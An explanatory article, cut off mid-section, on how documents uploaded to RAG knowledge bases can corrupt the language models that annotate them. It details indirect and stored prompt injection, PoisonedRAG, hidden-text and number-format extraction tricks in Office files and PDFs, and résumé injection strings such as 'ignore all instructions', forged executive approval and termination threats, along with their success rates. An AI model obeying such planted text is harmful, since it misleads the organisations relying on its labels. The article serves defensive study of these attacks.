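# Language models that annotate documents for knowledge bases: how uploaded text can corrupt them, and how to contain the damage

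## How documents are annotated before storage, and who can interfere

A knowledge base is a collection of documents that a system searches to answer questions. Companies fill knowledge bases with contracts, manuals, policies and support tickets, and many now add a language model. When an employee types a question, software finds passages that seem relevant, and the model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) points out that keeping knowledge in an outside store lets an organisation update it by refreshing an index, without retraining the model.

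Many of these systems also use a language model to process each document before it becomes searchable, a step few users ever see. This model, the annotator, reads the document and writes annotations such as a title, summary, keywords, category, date or score. The model that later reads the retrieved passages and replies to the user is the answering model. The two may be the same product, called with different prompts. The annotator reads whatever the document's author put in the file, and the author may have a strong interest in what the annotator writes.

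Suppose a company lets its suppliers upload documents to a shared library. One supplier uploads a contract guide, a long PDF that explains its terms of sale, renewal rules and liability limits. The annotator returns a topic, a sensitivity level, an effective date, a reliability score from 0 to 4, and a short summary. The topic, sensitivity level and score are closed-set annotations, because each value must come from a fixed list. The summary is a free-text annotation. The date falls between the two types, because its format is fixed but it can take many values.

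### From upload to answer

Ingestion is the whole process of turning an uploaded file into searchable records. Microsoft's *AI enrichment in Azure AI Search* describes how a component of the company's search service, called an indexer, retrieves the file from storage and then "cracks" it, or extracts its text and images. Software reconstructs the text, and the result can include words that nobody looking at the page would see.

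A whole contract guide is too long and covers too many topics to be a useful search result, so the software splits it into passages called chunks. AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* describes splitters that follow a document's section markers and others that cut at a fixed length, with some overlap so that each chunk keeps a little of its context.

Some systems annotate a document before splitting it into chunks, and others annotate afterwards. In one sample index, the software company deepset runs its annotation component, documented in *LLMMetadataExtractor*, on the full document before splitting. LlamaIndex, a widely used framework, splits first and annotates each chunk, as its *Metadata Extraction* page shows. When a model annotates the whole document in a single call, one hostile paragraph near the end can affect the record for all of it. Annotating chunk by chunk often fails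 to confine a paragraph's influence to its own chunk. For example, the annotation prompt in *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026) includes the model's summary of the previous chunk and a running list of subtopics from earlier ones, so text in one chunk can affect the annotations of the next.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ingestion ends when a database stores the embedding, the chunk and the annotations together.

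The rest happens each time someone asks a question. The retriever embeds the question *Q* and scores every stored text *T* by

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts and Sim is usually a dot product or a cosine. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring texts. A metadata filter, such as "reliability of at least 3", limits the search to records whose annotations pass. The software then places the question, the surviving texts and the developer's instructions in one prompt for the answering model. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this last step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P): the answer depends on the query, on what the retriever returned from the collection, and on the instruction prompt. Similarity decides what gets in. Whether a passage is true, or who wrote it, has no place in either formula unless an annotation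 brings it in.

### What each annotation controls

The set of annotations is fairly standard. *A Systematic Framework for Enterprise Knowledge Retrieval* (2025) has a model assign each segment a content type, keywords, named entities, primary and secondary categories, a summary, a likely user intent, and questions the segment could answer. How these values are used depends on the product.

Azure offers the most open-ended version. A developer writes a prompt, the service sends it to a chat model with the document's text, and the reply becomes searchable content in the index. Microsoft's *GenAI Prompt skill* includes one sample for summarizing a document and another for extracting every number in it, each paired with the fact it belongs to, in a fixed schema. Developers can filter on the resulting fields or use them in a scoring profile, which adjusts the ranking of results.

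In SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, the equivalent feature is the autofill column. Someone with the right permissions writes a question once, and the system saves the model's answer for each file in a column of the library. The answer can be free text, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. According to Microsoft's *Overview of autofill columns*, the saved answers can feed search, trigger a workflow, or set the criteria for an information protection label, which can restrict what people may do with a file. Microsoft's *Create autofill columns* explains that, in the preview version, the model automatically processes every newly uploaded file, whether or not the uploader has a licence for Microsoft's AI assistant. When the supplier's guide arrives in such a library, the model processes it without anyone at the company having to start it.

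Microsoft also points out that an autofill response is only text and can't itself execute a process. This limits the damage, but administrators can attach other actions to the saved value, and a wrong value can then trigger the wrong action. Existing permissions continue to apply, according to Microsoft's help page, so a changed column affects access to a file only where someone has tied a protection rule to that column.

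In LlamaIndex, annotations can affect answers more directly. LlamaIndex's *Defining and Customizing Documents* explains that, by default, the framework adds a record's metadata to the text that both the embedding model and the answering model receive. Each field appears on its own line with its name and value, and a blank line separates the fields from the chunk. A summary stored as metadata therefore changes the chunk's embedding, which affects which questions retrieve it, and the answering model also reads the summary. Fields set on a document are copied to every chunk cut from it. Developers can choose to hide a field from either model.

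For the supplier's guide, a plausible set-up looks like this:

| Annotation | Kind | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Closed-set | Filters and grouping; which team or workflow receives the guide |
| Sensitivity | Closed-set | Protection labels and, through them, access |
| Effective date | Date | Filters that keep only documents in force |
| Reliability, 0 to 4 | Closed-set | Ranking, or a cut-off below which the guide disappears from results |
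| Summary | Free-text | Display in result lists, the embedding, and text that the answering model reads |

Annotations influence the answering model unevenly. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that models use some kinds of metadata spontaneously, use others only when prompted to, and ignore others even then. So a line giving the guide a reliability of 4 might barely change the wording of an answer. A filter, by contrast, is ordinary code and will drop every record with a score below 3.

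### Why the annotator can mistake data for instructions

In Azure's summarising sample, the model receives a one-sentence system message and a request to summarise the following text, to which the service appends the document's text. The deepset template puts the document's content between a description of the required fields and an instruction to return only valid JSON, a structured text format. In both cases, the supplier's words and the developer's words form a single sequence, and the model predicts a continuation of the whole sequence. The heading that introduces the document is also part of that text, as are the special markers that separate a system message from a user message. Training teaches models to give weight to such signals, but nothing in how the models work prevents a sentence in the document from acting as a command.

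Prompt injection exploits this with text in a model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the developer or user. It is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no such separate channel, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". The agency's experts doubt that anyone will fully eliminate the problem, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports their advice to limit its impact instead.

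Security writers distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types instructions to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts them in material the model reads. An attack through an uploaded document is indirect.

Annotation adds to the confusion caused by the missing boundary, because the annotator has to let the document influence its output. A contract guide is full of harmless instructions, such as "notify the supplier in writing", and some of them should change an annotation. If the cover page has an instruction to treat the guide as confidential, a good annotator raises the sensitivity level. A rule that the model must never act on anything in the document would prevent correct annotations as well as the attack.

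If a strict output format permits only the values 0 to 4 in a field, the annotator can't return a paragraph of the supplier's prose there, but it can still return 4 for a guide that deserves 1. A schema also doesn't always stop bad output from moving on. When a model returns invalid JSON, the Azure skill issues a warning and passes along the raw string.

### What the attacker controls

In this threat model, the attacker is the supplier, who controls only the document. The supplier chooses the guide's wording, its layout and the contents of the file, but can't edit the annotator's prompt, alter the model, or write to the database. The employees who later ask questions are honest.

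This leaves out some well-studied attacks. Tran and colleagues also survey attackers who train a hidden trigger into the retriever or the answering model, so that it misbehaves when a certain phrase appears. A supplier who can only upload documents can't do that, but may still know how the pipeline works. Frameworks' default templates are public, and AWS lists the document parser, the text splitter and the prompt template as the parts of a pipeline that an attacker would study before placing hostile text.

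AWS recommends admitting only trusted documents where possible, but often it isn't possible. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Ask Astro, an open-source support chatbot that ingests official documentation, forum threads and GitHub comments. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* argues that developers include untrusted documents on purpose, because people want to search websites, comments and user-supplied files. The supplier library likewise exists so that outsiders can put documents in it.

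### Three different ways for the guide to do harm

The guide might state that customers must give 90 days' notice to cancel, when the signed contract allows 30. The annotator summarizes the guide accurately, including the 90-day notice period, so the summary is wrong about the contract. The file contains no instructions, and the annotator has done what the developer wanted.

It might also be that everything else in the guide is true, but it contains an instruction to whatever software reads it, and this instruction makes the annotator return a reliability score of 4 instead of 1.

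The annotator might instead get the topic, date and score right but copy or paraphrase an instruction from the guide into the summary. Weeks later, an employee's question retrieves the record, and the answering model follows the instruction. An instruction stored in a database where a later model may read it is called a stored prompt injection. The raw chunk can contain one too, so a system without an annotator is also vulnerable, but the summary gives the instruction a second place to be stored.

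People call all of these "poisoning", which causes trouble when they choose defences. A detector that catches every instruction will still miss the false notice period, and a fact-checker will find nothing wrong with the accurate guide whose text got the model to give it a 4. A useful test is to ask what a careful human clerk would have written about the same file. The clerk would have written the same summary as the model for the file with the false notice period, but would not have given the guide a 4 or included the stray instruction in the summary.

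The test is harder to apply to forged authority. Ask Astro joined GitHub comments into one string with a simple template, and Trail of Bits showed that a commenter could imitate the template to fake an entire discussion, including the author names. A line in the guide could likewise claim, falsely, that the buyer's own legal department approved it. The line would contain no command, but it might well raise the reliability score, and it might fool a clerk too. Whether the line counts as false content or as manipulation of the annotation seems to depend on what the annotator was instructed to trust when scoring.

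### Poisoning before annotation: PoisonedRAG

The best-known early demonstration of interference uses false content. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how many planted passages it would take to make a system without an annotator give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Their attacker can't see the existing texts or query the answering model, and in the harder "black-box" version knows nothing about the retriever either.

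A planted passage works only if the retriever selects it for the target question and the answering model gives the target answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question is easy to retrieve but gives the model no reason to produce the target answer. The researchers therefore combined text that matches the question with a short piece of false background, which a language model wrote to elicit the target answer.

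With five such passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. A reply counted as a success if it contained that answer anywhere. When the researchers checked the replies by hand, the figure for GPT-4, for example, was 92% rather than 97%.

The ratio of five in 2.7 million is a little misleading. The system retrieved five texts per question, and nearly all of them were planted, so the answering model saw almost nothing else. The result is better evidence of how easily an attacker can get planted texts retrieved than of how well a model judges between good and bad evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

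Zou and colleagues also compared their false passages with plain injected instructions, which succeeded on only 62% of the questions in that collection. The retriever had found the instruction texts less often, so the lower rate doesn't show that models resist instructions better than false passages. In a second collection, where the retriever found nearly all of the instruction texts, they succeeded 93% of the time.

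The models in these tests, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are now old. More recent evidence on false content comes from *RAGStress* (2026), in which a language model, with no attacker involved, wrote corrupted documents to imitate ordinary decay, such as stale or mis-entered facts. Corruptions that altered meaning overturned between 25% and 72% of the answers that the systems could give from clean documents. These errors were synthetic, so the range can't be used as an attack success rate, but it suggests that false text in the store still changes answers.

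### What annotation adds

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* has to guess each question in advance and plant passages for it. A supplier whose guide gets a reliability score of 4 doesn't need to foresee any question, because the annotator writes the score once and it applies to every search that filters or ranks by reliability, from any employee, on any subject the guide touches.

An annotation can also outlast the text that produced it. Azure has an optional cache that keeps the outputs of earlier runs for reuse. SharePoint updates a changed document's autofill columns only if someone manually reprocesses the file. This suggests that a supplier could upload a hostile version, wait for the columns to fill, and replace it with a clean one, leaving the old annotations in place. Trail of Bits found the same weakness in Ask Astro at an earlier step, ingestion, and rated it high severity. An attacker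 could post a thread just before ingestion and delete it just afterwards, and the text would remain in the database with no visible source for a moderator to find.

Annotation can also obscure who is making a claim. A reader can discount a sentence in the guide because it is plainly the supplier's claim, but a 4 in the reliability column looks like the company's own assessment. The same thing happens inside the answering model's prompt. LlamaIndex's sample record lists the page number and file name, which come from the file, alongside a title and section summary that a model wrote, and the default layout formats them all the same way. Neither a person nor a model reading that list can tell which lines the document's author could have influenced.

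Microsoft's *Best practices* tells developers to catch such errors by checking what the annotator writes, but notes that this is difficult for documents at large scale. A reviewer who skims a column of scores has no reason to question a 4. To see that it should have been a 1, they would have to read the guide themselves, and the company bought the annotator to avoid that work.

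## How extracted text can differ from the page a person sees

A reviewer who opens the supplier's guide to check whether it deserves its score may still miss the problem, because the page the reviewer sees can differ from the text the annotator gets. Word or a PDF viewer draws the page, while another program, the extractor, pulls the text out of the same file.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) defines an extraction divergence as any difference between E(f), the text extracted from a file *f*, and H_R(f), what a person sees when application *R* opens the file in its default view. The definition names the application because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice can display the same file differently. It specifies the default view because anyone who thinks to look can find speaker notes and hidden text in a few clicks.

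The careful clerk test still catches these cases, because a clerk reading the page would write a different annotation. But the annotator may have accurately described the extracted text, which nobody at the company has read.

### The extractor's three decisions

A modern Office file is a ZIP archive of smaller files. One holds the main text, and others hold headers, footers, comments, styles and properties. The specification for the format, Office Open XML, is more than 5,000 pages long, and extractors differ in how much of it they follow.

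An extractor first has to select which parts of a document to read. Word leaves text off the page when an author marks it as hidden, but some extractors include it anyway. With such an extractor, a hidden claim of a security certification would reach the annotator, which might mention it in the summary and raise the reliability score. Selection can also lose text. Li describes a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. If an extractor reads only the main body, the annotator's summary will omit the pressure limit, even though every sentence in it is correct.

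Next, the extractor has to interpret stored values. Li's main example is a budget spreadsheet in which cell B9 stores the number 1,000,000. The cell's number format, which the file stores separately, ends in a comma. In Excel, a trailing comma divides the displayed value by one thousand, so a person who opens the sheet sees $1,000 and may approve the budget. Microsoft's markitdown, a widely used converter, returns the stored number and ignores the format. An annotator working from that output would record a budget of 1,000,000. If the knowledge base has a field for contract size, the file is assigned to the wrong size range, and every filter on that field repeats the error.

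Even a capable model can miss a total that is a thousand times too large. When Li gave the extracted text to Claude Opus 5.5, the model checked the total against the line items and concluded that they matched, because the extractor had ignored the scaling on the line items too.

People also use this format honestly, to present figures in thousands, and this too can make the model's figure a thousand times too high. Under the heading "in thousands", a person reads $1,000 as a million dollars. A model that receives the heading with the stored number, $1,000,000, and takes both literally will report a billion.

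Finally, the extractor has to put the text in order, but text boxes on a slide have coordinates and no reading order. Some extractors follow the order in which the file lists the boxes, and others sort them by position. Li built a slide on which both methods fail. Three boxes in a row read "Contractor indemnifies Client". The file lists them from right to left, and each box is higher than the one to its left by one coordinate unit, which is far less than a pixel. Both methods produce "Client indemnifies Contractor", so the annotator records the wrong party as liable.

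Joining fragments causes a related problem. Word often splits a single word into several runs, which are stretches of text with their own formatting, so extractors join neighbouring runs. If the run before "authorized" contains the hidden letters "un", an extractor that reads hidden text will produce "unauthorized" where the page shows "authorized". Because "unauthorized" is an ordinary word, it doesn't look odd in the output.

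### What ten extractors did with Office files

To measure how common such behaviour is, Li examined ten open-source extractors, chosen for their popularity, their use as default loaders in frameworks, or the vendors behind them. Li read their source code, but it was hard to tell from the code what an extractor reads. One PowerPoint library declares the names of the elements it reads in one place and uses them in another, so a generic code search found two elements where a tailored analysis found 179. A team checking its own extractor would probably have the same difficulty. Li therefore also planted unique marker strings in parts of test files that can hold text, and looked for them in each extractor's output.

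Li calls each place where text can sit a channel. For 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. Extractors returned hidden text from 19 of these channels and left out visible text from the other 12. PowerPoint extractors mostly add hidden text. For example, markitdown returned text from nine invisible channels, including hidden slides, speaker notes and text placed off the slide. Word extractors mostly leave out visible text, and two of them dropped six visible channels each, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. With spreadsheets, six of seven extractors returned the stored number instead of the displayed one.

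Only Apache Tika applied the number format. It also kept more of the visible text than any other extractor on all three file formats, but it exposed the most hidden text, or close to the most. An organisation that picks an extractor for completeness may therefore also get more hidden text.

The count of 19 depends partly on the definition of invisible text. Speaker notes and image descriptions count as invisible because the default view leaves them out, but many organisations would want to search them.

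The features that cause these differences are common. Li checked 2,229 real Office files from a research corpus and national open-data portals. Of the Word documents, 7% contained hidden text and 56% had footers. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations, and 7% of the spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value. An intake rule that rejected files with these features would reject most of a normal company's presentations.

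### Five attacks that contain no instruction

Li turned the divergences into five attack scenarios and tried each one ten times on each of eight products. Li asked four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) to "Summarize this file", and gave four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Antigravity and GitHub Copilot CLI) a task suited to each document. The coding agents can choose their own tools for opening a file. An attack counted as successful if the response adopted the attacker's reading and mentioned no discrepancy.

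| Attack | What a person sees | What a misled extractor returns | Success in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | No security certification | A claim of certification | 65% |
| Dropped footer | A limit of 80 psi | No limit | 58% |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Reordered text boxes | Contractor indemnifies Client | Client indemnifies Contractor | 50% |
| Hidden prefix | authorized | unauthorized | 61% |

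The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and each product had at least one attack that succeeded in all ten trials. Because the trials mostly repeat the same few files, they are good evidence of how consistently a product behaves but weaker evidence of how often a new hostile file would work.

Success rates varied widely between products from the same vendor. The attacks misled Google's Gemini assistant in every trial, but misled Google's coding agent, Antigravity, in only 22%. They misled Anthropic's Claude assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. The two coding agents unpacked the file and inspected its parts, and in some trials Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

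None of the eight products is an ingestion pipeline, and an annotator is often in a weaker position than a coding agent. In Azure's annotation skill, for example, the model may receive only the extracted text. Li ran a controlled test closer to this situation, giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only markitdown's output and a neutral question, such as the total due on an invoice. For the four attacks tested (Li left out the reordered boxes), all three models gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials. With text from clean versions of the files, they always answered correctly. An annotator filling a field from the same text would very likely make the same mistake, because it has nothing to compare the text with.

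Li concludes that an attack's success depends on how a file reaches the model, not on which model reads it. A case study of Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, complicates this a little. All four models that Li tested there began with extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only that text, and all five attacks succeeded against them every time. Four attacks succeeded against GLM-5.3-max, while Grok-4.6-xhigh resisted all five because it also used a vision model to examine the rendered document. The choice of model therefore mattered within Notion, because some models went beyond the extracted text. A model can't do that in a pipeline that sends it text once and stores the reply.

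None of these files contains instructions to a model, so an injection detector has nothing to detect in a cell that holds 1,000,000 or a footer in its usual place. The files also contain no harmful code for a malware scanner to find. Three of the five attacks don't hide any text, so a filter for hidden text would miss them.

### Hidden text in PDFs and web pages

A PDF page is a series of drawing commands that refer to characters by code. The font determines the shape drawn for each code, and a separate table can specify the letter used when someone searches or copies the text. The PDF standard doesn't require the shape and the letter to match. Liu and Ming (2026) made PDFs in which the page showed one word and the table supplied another (*What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, the concurrent PDF study that Li cites).

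They confirmed 25 such differences between the page and the extracted text. Some involve the order of columns or incomplete font information, but the largest group involves hidden text. An attacker can make text white on a white background, shrink it almost to nothing, place it beyond the edge of the page, cover it with an opaque shape, or use a drawing mode that paints nothing. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two libraries for extracting PDF text, returned the hidden text in every case.

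Liu and Ming then sent their files to seven commercial services with requests for summaries or short answers. They counted a gap as working if the model repeated the attacker's content at least once in ten calls. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps worked on each service, and most of the successful attacks worked in at least eight calls out of ten. When they removed the gap and changed nothing else, the attacker's content appeared in none of 1,260 runs.

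A model's name doesn't reliably indicate which gaps between extracted and visible text it is exposed to. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure, which seems to filter out some tiny and off-page text. Three Anthropic models of different capability were exposed to the same 15.

Web pages and emails can also contain text that a person doesn't see. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists HTML comments, one-pixel fonts, and elements styled so that the browser doesn't display them. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025), 15% of 386 phishing emails contained invisible text. This shows that senders of hostile mail routinely hide text, but it is little evidence of attacks on annotators, because much of the hidden text was prose that seemed legitimate, often copied from real sources. Job applicants, however, already hide text in résumés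 for automated screeners to read.

Office files and PDFs also carry document properties, such as a title or author, that may not appear on any page. If the extractor includes them, the annotator receives text that a reviewer would find only by opening a separate window.

Invisible Unicode characters are harder to spot than white text, which anyone can see in the extractor's output. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space, and "tag" characters, which correspond to ordinary letters but normally have no visible shape. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection techniques, notes that models can still read a message written in them. A message in tag characters stays invisible in the extractor's output, so software has to find the characters by their numbers.

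When any of these channels carries an instruction, a detector can look for it, but extraction may already have removed the best clue. The PDF records that a sentence is white or off the page, while the extracted string contains only the sentence. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) hid instructions in PDFs and gave the extracted text to PromptGuard, Meta's injection detector, which caught about 25% of them. A detector that also used information about the PDF's drawing commands missed 2 of 973, though it wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

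All of those files were single-page synthetic documents from a generator the researchers had built. When they left one hiding method, an acrostic, out of training, the detector ranked the hostile file above its harmless twin only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

### What the 74.4% figure for data loaders means

Frameworks such as LlamaIndex open files with components called data loaders. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit with 19 ways of secretly adding or garbling content in Word, HTML and PDF files. The paper reports a 74.4% attack success rate across 357 scenarios with five popular loaders.

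The 74.4% success rate probably measures how often a manipulation survived into the loader's output, not how often it changed an answer. The paper's abstract doesn't define success, but it gives the rate for the loader tests. It then describes separate tests on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM, and claims "high success rates" for them without a figure. Li's controlled test is better evidence on whether an annotator would go on to write something wrong.

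### Rebuilding the visible text from the file

One countermeasure is to write an extractor that follows the format's display rules. Li's version, Prism, computes the visible text C(f) as

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f))))).

Prism first collects every piece of text in the file, then removes what the default view hides, applies formats such as the trailing comma, puts the pieces in order, and joins them. The rules depend on context, so Prism removes white text only if the page behind it is also white, and keeps a footer only if the main document refers to it. It returns 1,000 for the budget spreadsheet and restores the 80 psi limit in the pump manual.

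Two programs can display the same file differently. Li describes a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with the word "not" in a floating text box that one program may place before "valid" and another may place elsewhere. For such cases, Prism has a slower second component that renders the document in both LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, has a vision model read the two images, and flags the passage as ambiguous if the two readings differ.

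The first component takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown. The second takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and almost every presentation contain elements that need the second component. Processing 100,000 presentations one at a time would take about two weeks. The delay may matter less here than in a chat, because ingestion happens once per document and usually in the background.

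Prism defeated all five attacks. Li then made 28 more files with other wordings, values and hiding places. The three models from the controlled test answered wrongly in all 84 trials with ordinary extracted text and in none with Prism's text. But the same researcher designed the attacks and the defence, and the 28 files use only mechanisms the fast component handles. That component doesn't yet read the content of PowerPoint files, where Li found ten of the 19 channels that expose invisible text. It also let through a line of text half a point high, because the specification has no rule for when text is too small to see.

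Prism restores what the page shows but does not check whether it is true. If the supplier's guide visibly contains a false notice period or a request for a high score, that text reaches the annotator unchanged.

### Reading the page as an image

A pipeline can also ignore the file's text, turn each page into an image, and have a vision model or optical character recognition (OCR) software read the image. Text that the page doesn't show then can't reach the annotator. Liu and Ming found behaviour consistent with this in Gemini's web chat, where none of their 25 gaps worked on one-page files, although 12 had worked through Google's programming interface.

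They then padded the files with harmless pages and put the attack on the last one. None of the 25 gaps worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did at 120. Gemini had apparently switched to extracting text, with no sign of the change to the user. The supplier's contract guide is already long, and the supplier can make it longer.

Cost is probably the reason for the switch. Li puts the cost of extracting text at about a hundredth of the cost of rendering a document and reading it with a vision model, and the difference grows with each page. Rendering is therefore a reliable control only if the pipeline uses it for documents of every length. A buyer can test this by planting a harmless hidden marker at the end of a long file.

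Vision models also introduce errors when they transcribe a page. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* tested Gemini on a 317-page public inquiry report and found that it tended to "editorialise", or edit where it should copy. Every other model-based conversion tool in the study showed the same tendency. In a contract, a small stylistic edit can change an obligation, and the annotator would have no way to detect it.

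### Comparing the two versions

The remaining option is to keep the ordinary extractor and check its output against the visible page. *PhantomLint* (2025) uses this approach to detect hidden prompts, and found them in all 26 of its synthetic test documents (16 PDFs and 10 web pages). Prism also has a checking mode, which flagged 5 of 193 harmless Office files. In several of those five, the extracted text did differ from what a reader sees, for example because some text was outside the slide.

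A full comparison requires rendering every page, so Liu and Ming wrote a faster scanner that looks only for suspicious structures inside a PDF. On academic papers, it took under 0.3 seconds per file, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. It seldom flagged papers for hidden text, but its rule for incomplete fonts flagged 6.8% of 4,722 papers. The researchers inspected 30 of these font alarms, and all were harmless, mostly by-products of academic typesetting software. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, but advise against blocking files based on its results alone.

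Comparison also has to tolerate some differences, which an attacker can exploit. Presentations often list their text boxes out of reading order for innocent reasons, so Prism's checking mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines. If each box in the indemnity slide forms its own line, the reversed clause passes the check.

Somebody also has to decide which invisible text is legitimate. Speaker notes may be the most useful part of a training deck, and image descriptions help blind readers follow a document. A pipeline that deletes both will produce worse annotations for harmless files. It could instead pass them to the annotator labeled as text the page doesn't show, but the supplier would still control text that most reviewers never open.

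## How documents manipulate labels and scores

A supplier who wants a better reliability score only needs the extracted text of its document to move the annotator from one permitted value to another. The best measurements of how easily this happens come from hiring and education, where language models score résumés and essays whose writers want high marks. The results may differ for a company library.

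### Why a valid value can be false

Closed-set annotation can be written as a function. If L = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} is the list of permitted reliability scores, *P* is the developer's prompt and *d* is the document's text, the annotator returns, roughly,

y = argmax p(v | P, d), over all v in L,

which is the value in the list that the model rates most probable given everything in front of it.

Software that enforces an output format typically blocks every continuation that would break the format, so the model has to choose among the five allowed digits. But the supplier controls the document's text, and an added sentence can shift the probabilities of all five digits. The format does not affect which digit is most probable, so a correctly formatted score can still be false.

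To measure an attack, researchers can have a model label the same document twice, with and without the added text, and see whether the value changes. They don't need to know the correct label, which may be a matter of opinion for something like "reliability". But researchers calculate success rates from these changes in such different ways that the percentages can't be compared directly across studies.

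### Indeed's test of résumé labels

The job site Indeed labels how well each résumé matches an employer's criteria. While the company was considering language models for this work, Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), tested how easily a résumé could manipulate the labels. Their labeller computes

(criteria, job description, résumé) → {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}^N,

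with one label for each of *N* criteria. A 0 means that nothing in the résumé proves or implies that the person meets the criterion. The labeller used a feature of OpenAI's interface that guarantees output in the required format, so an attack could succeed only by changing one valid digit into another.

Before their experiments, Akdemir and Levy found real résumés on Indeed that contained text addressed to an AI, always in very small white letters. Most of these passages told the model to ignore its instructions and praise the applicant. For the experiments, they drafted ten strings with Google's Gemini. Some were orders, some were appeals for sympathy, and others were made to look like system messages. They inserted three copies of a string into the middle of each résumé, under a heading that presented the text as evaluation instructions.

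The researchers tested every string on five OpenAI models in 24 configurations, which combined twelve prompt arrangements with two output formats, making 1,200 experiments. Each experiment used the same 50 pairs of job and job seeker, which had 485 criteria in total.

An attack counted as successful if the share of 0 labels fell by a statistically significant amount after correcting for multiple comparisons. The success rate is therefore the share of experiments that met this test, not the share of résumés that the model mislabelled.

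| Model | Successful attacks, of 240 | Rate | Rate with best prompt | Rate with worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2 | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-4.1 | 23 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 117 | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 125 | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

A model's overall rate averages over configurations that no operator would run together. With gpt-4.1-mini, all ten strings worked under the worst prompt and none under the best, so few actual systems would have a rate close to the 52.1% average.

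The test is also coarse. About a third of the labels in Indeed's full dataset were 0, and a rough calculation from that share suggests that an attack counted only if it reduced the 0s by about ten percentage points. An attack that corrupted 5% of the labels would probably have been recorded as a failure. The 0.8% for o4-mini is therefore good evidence against large shifts but weak evidence against occasional ones.

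Counting 0s also misses some changes that would matter in a document library. If the library hides everything that scores below 3, a rise from 1 to 4 would make a hidden document visible, but the main measure wouldn't count it. It would count a rise from 0 to 1, even though the document would stay hidden. Akdemir and Levy also investigated a version that counted increases in 4s.

### What changed the success rate at Indeed

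The arrangement of the prompt mattered about as much as the model. Pooled over all five models, attacks succeeded 4% of the time with the best arrangement and 54% with the worst. The worst arrangements gave the model no warning about untrusted text. The best one put the résumé in the user's message, wrapped it in tags marking it as untrusted, and warned immediately before and after it that this particular candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation.

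The labeller gave that warning for clean résumés too. Akdemir and Levy expected this to distort the baseline, but only o4-mini reacted, sometimes refusing to produce any output. However, they looked mainly at labels of 0 and left the warnings' effect on overall label quality to future work.

One of the two output formats included a true-or-false field in which the model reported whether the résumé contained an attempt at manipulation. Across all prompts, attacks succeeded in 182 of 600 experiments (30%) without this field and 135 of 600 (about 23%) with it. Perhaps answering the question makes the model discount manipulative text when it assigns the labels.

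The benefit depended on where the résumé was placed. When it was in a user message or a message carrying results from software tools, the field cut successful attacks from 141 to 90 out of 450. When it was in the system message, next to the developer's instructions, attacks succeeded 41 times out of 150 without the field and 45 times with it.

The wording of the string mattered as well. The most successful one, at 47%, falsely claimed that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate. A supplier could make the same kind of claim with the forged legal approval described earlier. The next most successful strings posed as system tests or threatened the model with termination. Most appeals to pity did badly, and a story about a charity for homeless children came last with 8%. A plain order to ignore all instructions, the closest match to what applicants paste into résumés, succeeded in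 17% of experiments. The real strings that Indeed found may therefore be weaker than what a slightly more inventive applicant would write.

### How many individual labels move

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested attacks on models that sorted job candidates into three classes: not a match, a potential match or a strong match. They counted an attack as successful whenever a candidate's class went up. They used 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles with real job postings, and four kinds of hidden text: a direct instruction, a list of keywords from the posting, an invented job, and a notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements.

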